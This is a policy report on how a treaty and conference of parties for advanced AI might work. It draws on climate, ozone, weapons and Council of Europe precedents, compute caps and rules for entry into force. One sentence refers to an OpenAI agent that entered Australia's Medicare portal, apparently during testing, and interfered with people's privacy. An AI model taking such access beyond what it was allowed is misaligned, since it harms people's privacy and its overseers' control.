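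Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin in 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Campaigners said most countries supported work on a new treaty, and accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block wording it opposes. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, nevertheless called the outcome a significant achievement and urged governments to start work straight away.

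In October 1995, parties to the same convention adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before armies had used them widely. It took effect in 1998. That decision also required consensus, so the voting rule cannot fully explain the different outcomes for blinding lasers and autonomous weapons. Armies could give up blinding lasers and keep the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs. Autonomy is useful in many kinds of weapon, and the states developing it fear that their rivals will gain an advantage. Advanced AI resembles autonomous weapons more than blinding lasers in this respect.

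### What the climate COPs have achieved

COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 without a cover decision, the overall political statement its presidency had sought. The Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that negotiations ran almost 50 hours over schedule, and Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) calls the conference the longest COP in history. The proposed "Antalya Pact" acknowledged that warming was likely to exceed 1.5°C but did not mention fossil fuels. The EU, the UK and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected it.

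So the states that used their veto at the end wanted a stronger text. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for refusing a compromise that many developing countries would have accepted. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that often criticizes rich countries' positions in these talks. The European Commission, which now wants to review the consensus rule, says more than 130 countries wanted to reaffirm earlier commitments, including the shift away from fossil fuels.

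If the Commission is right, these countries would easily have won the simple majority vote that Panama has called for. A two-thirds vote would have been close, since they would have needed 131 votes if all 196 participating countries had voted. Voting would produce clearer statements, and perhaps sooner, but they would still not be binding, so an oil exporter would not have to produce less oil.

The rest of the conference went better. The parties adopted 46 decisions, including one that settled a long dispute over how to govern a fund for adapting to climate change, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. But Chatterjee and Kung report that the parties failed to agree on a programme for cutting emissions faster and on guidance for national climate plans. The parties also postponed the agenda item on how the climate talks should make decisions.

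The United States, the world's second-largest emitter, sent no delegation to COP30 or COP31. A COP can continue without a major state, but it cannot make that state explain its conduct. Other governments may also hesitate to accept costs that a competitor avoids. A US absence from an AI COP would be worse because so many leading developers are American.

The meetings have also become huge. Conferences before Kyoto in 1997 drew an average of 2,700 people, according to Sharma's *Reimagining a Fit for Purpose Climate Regime* (2026). For COP31, Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP31?* (2026) counted 92,934 people on the provisional in-person lists, of whom only 18,812 were on the parties' main delegation lists. Daily Sabah reports a later, higher figure of 124,611 registrations for the official negotiating area.

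According to Sharma's report of a seminar in New Delhi, this growth makes compromise harder, because negotiators rely on chance meetings and informal talks that are harder to have in a crowd. Small delegations cannot follow all the meetings held at once. Recent COPs have cost $150 million to $250 million each to organise, which many poorer countries cannot afford. Benito Müller, a speaker at the seminar, proposed holding the negotiations in Bonn, in a centre with room for about 5,000 people, and moving the political summits and trade fairs elsewhere.

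Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, credits the Paris Agreement, which governments adopted at the 2015 climate COP, with helping to lower projected warming this century from almost 5°C to 2.6°C. This is probably too generous, because solar panels and batteries also became much cheaper and some older projections assumed an implausible growth in coal use. But climate policies helped create the markets that brought those prices down, so the COPs deserve some credit.

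According to Down To Earth's *COP31*, the UN Environment Programme found that national climate plans, if fully carried out, would cut global emissions by 11 to 15% from 2025 to 2035. That is far less than the 45% cut required to keep peak warming to between 1.7°C and 1.8°C.

The Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* traces part of this weakness to a choice about participation. Under the Kyoto Protocol, states negotiated binding targets, which probably discouraged some countries from taking part. The United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement, each state sets its own target and has no legal duty to meet it, so nearly every state joined but many chose weak targets. A similar treaty on AI might attract the host states, but it would let them promise only the precautions their companies already take.

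### The Antalya AI Pledge

The Turkish presidency of COP31 and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technologies, also launched the Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge on 16 November 2026. It covers the electricity, water and materials that AI uses, and how AI could help address climate change. It has no provisions on dangerous capabilities or loss of control.

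The pledge is not a decision of the parties. Companies, cities and research institutes can sign it alongside governments. Signatories support four kinds of action:

- powering and building data centres sustainably;
- buying and managing AI responsibly over its whole life, including the disposal of hardware;
- measuring and reporting AI's environmental effects;
- paying for AI tools and computing capacity for climate work, especially in poorer countries.

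COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* states that its aims are voluntary and "create no new obligations", although ITU (2026) announced that signatories "commit to measurable actions". Governments can tick boxes for further commitments, such as asking AI providers to disclose their energy use. Signatories are also invited to review their collective progress at each COP from 2027 to 2030.

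By the end of COP31, 11 governments had signed the AI climate pledge: Algeria, Andorra, Brazil, Colombia, Germany, Luxembourg, Sierra Leone, Somalia, South Korea, Turkey and Uganda (Discover Magazine, 2026). The United States and China had not. Alibaba was the only large technology company to join. The pledge stays open to new signatories until COP32 in late 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *World's Biggest Tech Firms Snub AI Climate Pledge At COP31*. Evan Tachovsky of the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, supported the pledge's direction but said it lacked ways to hold signatories to account.

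A host country can arrange a pledge like this quickly because no one has to negotiate it with every party. But although the pledge imposed no obligations and its subject was fairly uncontroversial, neither of the two leading AI powers joined. A COP on advanced AI would require much more of them.

### Why the ozone treaty worked better

The ozone regime shows how much a COP can achieve under better conditions. In May 1985, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect at the start of 1989. At first it only required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals responsible, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties adjusted this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

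Every UN member state has since joined, and the parties have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the protocol controls. In 2022, the protocol's scientific panel projected that the ozone layer would recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

The CFC industry was small enough to regulate because only a small number of chemical companies made CFCs, and one of them, DuPont, produced about a quarter of the world's supply. These companies could also make the replacements, so a universal ban could open a new market for them. By contrast, fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, and some governments depend on selling them.

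Substitutes for CFCs were available or within reach. Some electronics factories found that they could clean circuit boards without CFCs and save money. A firm deadline gave companies a reason to invest in the substitutes that weren't ready in 1987. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and the parties agreed in 2016 to cut those back too.

Complying with the Montreal Protocol cost much less than the damage it prevented. Before the United States joined, US officials estimated that the benefits, mainly fewer skin cancers, would far exceed the costs. Developing countries got more time to comply and, from 1991, money from a dedicated fund. Restrictions on trade with non-members also made staying out costly.

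Advanced AI resembles CFCs in that only a few companies can build the most capable systems. But a government that bans a dangerous system may be forcing a company to give up its main product, and no one can promise that a safer system will be as useful. Governments also regard AI as a source of military and economic power, which they never did with CFCs.

The comparison is more encouraging if a treaty requires less than a ban. Independent tests and secure facilities would cost less than a ban, and a rule that bound every company would keep careless competitors from gaining an advantage. The Montreal Protocol also began with modest limits, which the parties tightened as the science became clearer and substitutes improved. Governments could do the same with AI, provided the first rules came early enough to matter.

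### What would help or slow a COP on AI

Infrequent meetings would be a problem for a COP on AI. The biodiversity COP normally meets every two years, and AI developers release several generations of models in that time. Even a yearly meeting would be too slow to respond to a dangerous system that a company plans to release next month. A smaller body with authority to act between sessions would help. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a 41-member Executive Council that meets several times a year.

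Governments also find it easier to restrict a technology before their companies and armies depend on it. But they have less evidence of harm at that stage and may settle for advice, as the biodiversity COP's early decisions show. Early restriction is already getting harder for advanced AI, because the leading companies have large investments to protect. It may still be possible for particular uses or capabilities that nobody has yet developed.

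A narrow subject also makes agreement easier. The ozone negotiators dealt with a short list of chemicals, while the climate COP handles energy, farming, forests, finance and trade, so a dispute about one can hold up agreement on another. An AI conference that also tried to settle jobs, copyright and military use would probably have the same problem. But a conference that dealt only with catastrophic risks would offer less to countries that mainly want access to the technology, so they might not attend.

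The hardest choice is whether to let states opt out of new rules. With an opt-out, one or two host states could exempt most of the world's leading AI developers from any rule they dislike, but without one, those states may refuse to join. The Montreal Protocol's members accepted adjustments without an opt-out only because they had already agreed on which chemicals to control, and states have not yet agreed on which AI systems are dangerous enough to control.

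## What would an AI treaty with its own conference of parties contain?

Governments have negotiated one AI treaty with its own conference of the parties (COP), the Council of Europe's 2024 convention. It protects human rights but sets no limit on how powerful an AI system may become, and by late October 2026 it had not entered into force. Researchers and campaigners have proposed treaties aimed at advanced AI. The strictest would have banned GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

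### A convention about human rights

The *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a treaty of the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union and oversees the European Convention on Human Rights. States outside Europe can also join. The treaty's parties must ensure that what people do with AI systems, from design to decommissioning, is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

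Most of the duties are broad. Each party must have measures on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. People whose rights are significantly affected by an AI system must be able to get enough information to contest its decisions and to complain to an authority. Article 16, the closest to a safety rule, requires parties to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, taking account of the severity and probability of harm. "Where appropriate", parties must also require developers to test a system before its first use and after any significant change.

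The text deliberately sets no threshold of capability or computing power and does not specify what a test must show. Hoxtell (2025) argues in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that broad principles can outlast particular technologies, as they have in the Council's older convention on cybercrime. But he expects governments to apply them unevenly, so two parties could both claim to comply while requiring very different tests.

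Article 23 creates the conference of the parties and gives it six tasks:

- to help parties apply the convention, and to identify problems, including any that their reservations and declarations cause;
- to consider additions and amendments;
- to make recommendations on how to interpret and apply the text;
- to exchange information on legal, policy and technological developments;
- to help parties settle disputes amicably;
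- to cooperate with outside groups, including through public hearings.

The Council's Secretary General convenes the conference "whenever necessary" rather than on a fixed timetable. The Secretary General must call a meeting if it is requested by a majority of the parties or by the Committee of Ministers, which represents the 46 member governments. The parties must adopt rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the convention entering into force.

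Hoxtell hopes that the conference will issue guidance on new risks and perhaps strengthen the parties' obligations. The guidance is realistic, but the conference cannot strengthen obligations by itself, because an amendment needs the approval of the Committee of Ministers and then the acceptance of every party. Japan or Canada could therefore join and have an equal voice in the conference but no vote in the Committee.

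Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about AI in the public sector and about the risks from private companies. The conference decides the format, so it could ask for detailed evidence or accept a few pages of general description. Hoxtell points out that the first states to ratify will set the precedent, and that demanding extensive disclosure could discourage other states from joining.

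### What parties can leave out

The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, each party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change the declaration at any time.

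Norway declared that it would apply the convention's obligations to private companies. The European Union declared the same, but will do so through its own AI Act. Ukraine declared that it would take other measures but did not specify them.

Hoxtell describes this arrangement as an opt-in, because companies are outside the detailed rules unless a government brings them in, while Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*, calls it an opt-out. Neither label quite fits the treaty, since a party cannot ignore companies altogether. But a government that prefers voluntary promises from its AI industry could argue that such promises are appropriate measures, and the conference could only recommend that it do more.

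Two other exemptions matter for advanced AI. Parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A dangerous training run inside a company's data centre would therefore probably be exempt.

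The research exemption would not cover everything a developer does before release. If the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was being tested at the time, the convention could apply, because the test interfered with people's privacy. But Australia has not signed the convention, and the United States has signed but not ratified it. Even if both were parties, the US government could choose its own measures for OpenAI. Article 25 might be the most useful provision. It asks parties to share information about significant risks, including those that arise in research and in the private sector. It applies to unreleased systems too, but parties only have to share information "as appropriate".

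*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* criticises the convention for not mentioning extinction, but the convention is still relevant to catastrophe. An AI system that killed large numbers of people would violate the right to life, and Article 16 makes precautions depend partly on the severity of the harm. However, the convention lets each government decide what this means for the most capable systems, and it exempts much of the research and military work in which the danger might arise.

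### How the exemptions got in

Hoxtell reconstructed the negotiations from documents and seven interviews, most of them with participants. All 46 member states took part, along with observers such as the United States, Japan and Canada, but the European Commission and the United States dominated. The Commission, which negotiated for the EU's members, slowed the talks until it had a mandate in November 2022 and a clearer idea of what the EU's own AI Act would contain. Serious bargaining began in the spring of 2023, and the negotiators finished in March 2024.

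The United States insisted that it could accept binding rules only for the public sector. Congress had not passed a general law on AI, and President Biden's executive order applied mainly to federal agencies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position. The Commission wanted the rules to cover companies by default while letting states exempt them, but it gave way and secured only a requirement that each party declare what it will do.

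The two sides swapped positions on national security. American officials, who kept companies out of the detailed rules, wanted it included, partly because they thought a government like China's could not then join without accepting limits on surveillance. The EU could not agree and kept national security out, because its member states control their own security and had already excluded it from the AI Act.

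Germany, France and several other EU members also preferred a weaker text that many states would join to a stronger one that few would. A weaker text made little difference to them, since the AI Act would bind their companies anyway. Campaign groups, which governments had excluded from the drafting group, argued that most of the risks came from private companies. Companies mostly kept quiet because they could see that the treaty would not create new duties for them, and they sent fewer representatives after a working draft appeared in July 2023.

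These were mostly friendly democracies, and China, India and Russia were absent. A treaty that included all the main host states would be harder to negotiate, and it would have to regulate the two subjects this group set aside. But the American refusal was partly due to domestic law. If Congress passed a law regulating frontier developers, a future administration could accept international rules that matched it.

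### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty register (overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed 21 signatories: the EU and 20 states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Israel, Ukraine and Uruguay. Albania was the latest to sign, in June. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

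The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, three of them from Council members. It should get them eventually, because the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and several smaller European countries have signed. Hoxtell thinks the United States is highly unlikely to ratify it under President Trump. The conference will therefore probably begin as a European body with a few distant members, and the EU will have the most influence over its rules.

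### A ban on superintelligence, article by article

A treaty at the other extreme would stop the development of the most powerful systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone. The book's online material includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The drafters say that they are not experts in international law, that their numbers are guesses, and that governments might spread the provisions over several treaties.

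Under Article I, each party promises not to build superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. Since nobody knows when further progress would produce it, the parties also give up activities that materially advance towards it. Article IV turns this into limits on training, measured in the number of calculations a computer performs:

- Below 10^22 operations, anyone may train a system without permission.
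- From 10^22 to 10^24, the state must report the run in advance and hand over the training code. A new international agency can monitor the run, pause it or refuse it, but if the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run is approved.
- Above 10^24, training is banned unless the agency's council makes an exception, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars.

A separate limit of 10^23 operations applies to further training of an existing model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 operations to train GPT-3 in 2020 and about 2 × 10^25 to train GPT-4. With the agency's approval, the treaty would allow a new training run about three times as large as GPT-3's, but GPT-4's would be about twenty times the ceiling. The EU's AI Act has a much milder rule. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic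 risk, and it requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk.

Article V requires any chip cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a facility that the state has declared to the agency. States have 120 days to find these clusters and move them. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips.

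The chip limit and the training limits should support each other. The chip limit gives good protection against someone training a large new model, but much weaker protection against someone improving a stolen one. By the treaty's own definition, an H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 and would need two years of continuous use to reach 10^24 operations. Real training usually gets less than half the theoretical speed, so a hidden developer with an undeclared cluster of this size would need more than four years to break the main limit. The same cluster could reach the limit of 10^23 for further training in 73 days at full speed, or in about six months at 40% of it.

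The draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency with the same three parts as the body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. The conference of the parties meets at least once a year, and each state has one vote. It sets overall policy, adopts the budget, elects members of the executive council, considers compliance and revises the annexes when the council recommends it. A technical secretariat, led by a director-general, does the daily work. The executive council has 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council always have seats, but none has a veto.

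| | Council of Europe convention | If Anyone Builds It draft |
|---|---|---|
| Core duty | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Do not build superintelligence, or permit work that materially advances towards it |
| Numerical limits | None | Training above 10^24 operations banned; clusters above 16 H100s declared and monitored |
| Private companies | Each party chooses how to address their risks | Same limits as for governments |
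| National security | Exempt; defence excluded | Covered, with protection for secrets |
| Unreleased systems | Mostly excluded | Covered from the start of training |
| What the conference decides | Its own procedure, the format of reports, and recommendations | Policy, budget, council elections and annexes |
| How the rules change | Amendments need approval by the Committee of Ministers and acceptance by every party | The council can change the limits by majority; amendments to the articles need every party |
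| Entry into force | Five ratifications, three of them by Council of Europe members | No clause |

The conference does not control the most important number in the draft, the ceiling on training. The director-general can change it immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Council members have 24 hours to look for consensus and then vote. Ten of the 15 must be present, and a majority of those voting is enough, so six states could change the limit for every party.

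This is far faster than any procedure that existing COPs use, and an advanced AI treaty would need something like it. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a training run at the same limit two years later would match one that had used eight times as much computation. The draft's ban on efficiency research is meant to slow this, but no one can be sure it would work everywhere.

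The speed has a political drawback, because China and the United States could each lose a vote on how much computing their companies may use. A state that disliked the result could leave, but only after giving a year's notice and surrendering or disabling its large chip clusters. Few governments would accept these terms in advance unless they already agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares about the danger. A more acceptable version might require a larger majority that included most of the host states, but let a smaller majority tighten the limits for a fixed period in an emergency.

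### Other proposals for advanced AI

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a simpler draft in 2023, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Its main provision bans developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computing power. The parties would also prepare and test emergency plans, protect whistleblowers and promise to avoid an arms race. They would negotiate an enforcement agency afterwards, so the ban could start before the agency existed, which is an advantage if time is short. But a cap without an agency would leave each government to judge its own companies, and someone would still have to lower the cap as training became more efficient.

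In 2024, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, published a very different plan by Duncan Cass-Beggs and his co-authors. They proposed a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges with three aims: to realise and share the benefits of AI, to reduce risks on a global scale, and to reach legitimate decisions about humanity's future with AI. The aim of sharing benefits gives countries without AI companies a reason to join. Like the climate convention, it would leave most specific commitments to protocols. Its COP would matter more than the one in Miotti and Wasil's plan, because the parties would still have to work out most of their duties.

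Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, criticise most proposals for new AI institutions for relying on loose analogies, such as "an IAEA for AI", and saying little about the treaty itself. They compare a framework convention with separate treaties on single issues and conclude that a framework convention may be the most workable choice, but warn that many have been ineffective. They favour a hybrid that covers a wide range of AI issues and, where states already agree, imposes specific duties with the means to carry them out.

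### Start broad or start narrow?

These proposals differ over which agreement should come first. One option is a broad convention that as many states as possible would join, with protocols added later. The other is a narrow treaty that would set a binding limit on the most dangerous activity from the start, even if only a few states accepted it.

The ozone regime is the best evidence for starting with a broad convention. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed states to cooperate on research and gave them a forum, without requiring them to make fewer ozone-depleting chemicals. When the evidence of ozone loss became alarming, they adopted the Montreal Protocol, only two and a half years after the convention. Governments disagree about the dangers of AI much as they disagreed about ozone in 1985. A broad convention would let them build a secretariat, a common scientific basis and a habit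 of reporting before they settle that disagreement. Support from countries that mainly want access to AI would also make later limits look less like an attempt by the leading powers to keep the technology for themselves.

The climate regime is the main counterexample. Its first protocol took effect in 2005, 13 years after governments adopted the framework convention, and that would be far too slow for AI. A broad treaty can also reduce the pressure for a stronger one, because a government can point to its membership while its companies carry on as before.

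For the narrow approach, the best precedent is the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had failed for years to agree on a complete ban, mainly because of a dispute over how to inspect for underground tests. They left underground tests out, concluded the treaty in less than two weeks that July, and had it in force by October. Only a few states host frontier AI developers, so they too could settle a limit among themselves without waiting for nearly 200 governments. A binding limit also offers each of them a promise that its rival will stop at the same point, which a statement of principles cannot.

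The 1963 test ban treaty is a better precedent for a modest first step than for a ban on frontier training. The nuclear powers that signed it gave up only one kind of test and kept developing weapons through underground tests, and other countries could detect a test in the atmosphere from far away. A low compute cap would end the main business of some of the world's most valuable companies. France and China refused to join the treaty and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively. Their fallout harmed people but did not defeat the treaty's purpose, whereas a single major AI power outside a ban on superintelligence could defeat that ban's purpose completely.

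Javadi also favours depth. He wants a UN treaty that covers companies and national security, even if few states join at first, and hopes that membership would grow. He acknowledges the example of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear power has joined. That treaty may strengthen the stigma against the weapons, but it has not removed any. A narrow AI treaty can work with few members only if they include the host states.

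The hybrid that Villalobos and Maas recommend is the most promising answer, provided that states cannot join the broad part and ignore the binding part. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons solved this problem by opening with three protocols and requiring each state to accept at least two of them to become a party. An AI convention could open with protocols on incident warnings, independent testing and secure facilities, and require each new member to accept at least one or two. Host states might have to accept all three.

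Governments still agree on little. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that the most capable AI systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement was binding or implied support for a compute cap. The first binding protocol would probably have to cover warnings and tests, and people who think superintelligence is only a few years away will reasonably consider that too little.

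### One institution or several?

A broad convention would also tend to make its COP the centre of AI governance, which governments may not want. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of trade, environmental and arms control bodies to examine centralisation in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020).

They found two advantages in a central institution. It can have more political influence than separate bodies. The World Trade Organization, for example, has made governments cautious about using trade restrictions in environmental treaties. It is also more efficient, since states pay for one secretariat and send one delegation. This matters most to small countries, which cannot staff a dozen parallel negotiations.

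One disadvantage of an AI treaty is that it would be slow to negotiate. In trade talks, agreement took longer as membership grew. Governments completed their first round of tariff cuts in 1947 in well under a year, but the Uruguay Round, with more than 120 participants and a much wider agenda, lasted from 1986 to 1994. A central body designed for today's AI systems might also be hard to reform when the technology changes. And because strict rules discourage states from joining, it faces a choice between strict rules and wide membership, which divided the Council of Europe's negotiators.

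Other effects depend on the design. If there are several institutions, a government can look for the one with the weakest rules. Hoxtell reports a concern that strong regional treaties provoke weaker rivals at the UN, and was told this had happened with the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention. But competition can also help, because states stuck in one forum can make progress in another. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be better than fragmentation, but a badly designed one could be worse.

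Dangerous capabilities, security and serious incidents would fit together in one treaty because they involve the same companies and tests. The Council of Europe's conference could continue to deal with human rights, and a separate COP for advanced AI could exchange information with it. Their work would sometimes overlap, for instance where a government used an advanced system to watch its own population.

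### Who could stop the treaty from taking effect?

Any AI treaty needs a condition for entry into force, and that condition determines who can block the treaty. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement both required ratification by at least 55 parties that accounted for at least 55% of emissions. The Kyoto Protocol counted only the carbon dioxide that developed countries had emitted in 1990, while the Paris Agreement counted all greenhouse gases from all countries.

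The United States had produced about 36% of the emissions that counted under the Kyoto Protocol, and Russia about 17%. When the United States refused to ratify in 2001, the remaining countries still had 64%, which was enough for the treaty to take effect. Without Russia they had only 47%, which was too little, so Russia could decide whether it took effect. Russia ratified in November 2004, after long bargaining, and the protocol entered into force the following February. Under the Paris Agreement, China accounted for about 20% of the emissions that counted and the United States for 18%, so even together they could not have blocked it. The agreement took effect within a year of its adoption.

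An AI treaty could base its threshold for entry into force on shares of computing power instead of emissions. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) compiled data on 500 large AI computing systems and found that the United States had about 75% of their total performance and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for everyone else. A state can block the treaty alone if all other states' combined share is below the threshold, so the United States could block it at any threshold above about 25%, and China at any threshold above about 85%.

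| Required share of computing power | Could the treaty take effect without the US (25% left)? | Without China (85% left)? | Without both (10% left)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 25% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 55% | No | Yes | No |
| 85% | No | Yes | No |
| 90% | No | No | No |

Under the 55% rule, the United States would have a veto and China would not. The United States would meet the computing requirement by itself, and the treaty would then need only 54 other parties of any size. China would have little reason to accept a rule that let its rival, but not China itself, decide whether the treaty took effect.

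A requirement of 90% would treat the two countries equally. The treaty could not take effect without both of them, and because together they have exactly 90%, no third country could hold it up by withholding the last few per cent. The requirement would also protect whichever ratified first, since neither would be bound until the other was. But either government could stop the treaty for everyone.

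These results depend on rough data. By its compilers' estimate, the dataset covered only about 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in early 2025, and Chinese systems are especially hard to count. The American veto under a 55% rule is fairly safe from such errors, because it would disappear only if the true US share were 45% or less. The results under a 90% rule are much more sensitive to errors. If the United States and China together had 88%, other countries would become necessary too, and if China had only 9%, it would lose its veto.

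The parties would also have to decide whether to count chips towards the owner's state or the state where they are located, because American companies operate data centres in other countries. The treaty would need a fixed date for the count, as the Kyoto Protocol had. Without one, a state could gain a veto by building data centres while the ratifications came in, or lose one because other states built them. Pilz and his co-authors found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers was doubling every nine months, so shares could change considerably in that time.

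Requiring ratification by named, indispensable states before the treaty enters into force would avoid these problems. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states, and it entered into force in 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature. China and France, the other two nuclear powers at the time, were not named and did not join until 1992. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 named 44 states, several of which have never ratified it, so it is still not in force. An AI treaty should therefore name as few states as possible, which at present probably means only the United States and China.

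## Who could convene the parties?

A treaty on advanced AI has no parties to convene until it exists, so someone must first persuade governments to negotiate one. Any state or international organisation may send the invitations, but the choice should depend on whether the United States and China would accept and whether other governments would have a real say. The United Nations can bring nearly every government together, but its AI forum has no mandate to negotiate rules. The United States and China could settle the most between themselves, but in September 2026 they agreed only to talk and to set up a channel for incidents.

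| Possible convener | Who takes part | What it produces now | Are the United States and China in it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Experts on the panel; any UN member in the Dialogue | Scientific reports and discussion | Both belong to the UN, but the United States voted against the panel's membership |
| China's World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding signatories | Cooperation among its members | Only China |
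| The AI summits | Governments and companies that the host invites | Non-binding declarations | Both signed in 2023 and 2026 |
| Coalitions led by Norway, Finland and France | 32 states behind the Nordic call, 18 leaders behind the Paris one | Shared commitments on testing and incidents | Neither signed the Nordic call at its launch |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Talks and a channel for incidents | Both |

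### The UN's panel and Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research without recommending policies. It would be the natural scientific adviser to a COP, as the climate panel is to the climate talks. Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations* quotes Guterres as saying that the panel's first report showed AI guardrails are trailing capabilities. But the panel cannot require a company to open its systems to inspection. When it published its brief on the loss of human control in September 2026, Guterres could only encourage AI companies and safety institutes to engage with it, as WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports.

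The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners, first held in Geneva in July 2026. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, its mandate is to discuss international cooperation, share lessons and hold open discussions on AI governance. It cannot adopt rules. The International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO help run its joint secretariat, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*.

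The Dialogue's main achievement so far is its attendance, which included many governments that earlier AI meetings had not reached. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) reported that 118 countries belonged to no significant international initiative on AI governance. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He presumably meant specialised meetings, because the General Assembly, to which almost all governments belong, had already passed resolutions on AI.

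The Dialogue could do preparatory work for a treaty without negotiating one. In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* proposed that the Dialogue produce a Global AI Governance Roadmap with detailed annexes. One annex would set out a common framework for testing frontier models, with shared risk categories, disclosure thresholds and minimum transparency requirements. A first protocol on testing would need all of these. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) argues that governments already have a roadmap for dealing with the risks.

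The General Assembly could then vote to open formal negotiations. In December 1990, it set up a committee open to every member to negotiate a climate convention, which governments adopted in May 1992. No country has a veto in the Assembly, so the United States could not prevent such talks, though it could stay away.

A permanent agency is a more distant possibility. A United Nations advisory body that Guterres appointed discussed the idea in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) but did not recommend it. Its members thought governments might need an institution that could monitor, verify and enforce if the risks from AI became more serious.

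American opposition is the UN's main weakness. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel has worked without American approval, but a treaty without the United States would not bind the country that hosts most of the leading developers.

### What the Bridgetown call asks for

On 23 November 2026, Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. It ended with a call for UN members to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. According to allAfrica, which republished the UN's own news report, the framework would include:

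- precautions that all countries have in common;
- compatible ways of testing AI systems;
- explicit standards and protections;
- a minimum level of openness;
- outside evaluators and overseers for the most advanced models;
- help for countries in carrying all this out.

Guterres also asks states to develop the framework "within the next year" and to back it with "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. That is a much bigger request than beginning discussions. A government could claim to have answered the call from Bridgetown merely by sending a delegate to a first meeting in 2027.

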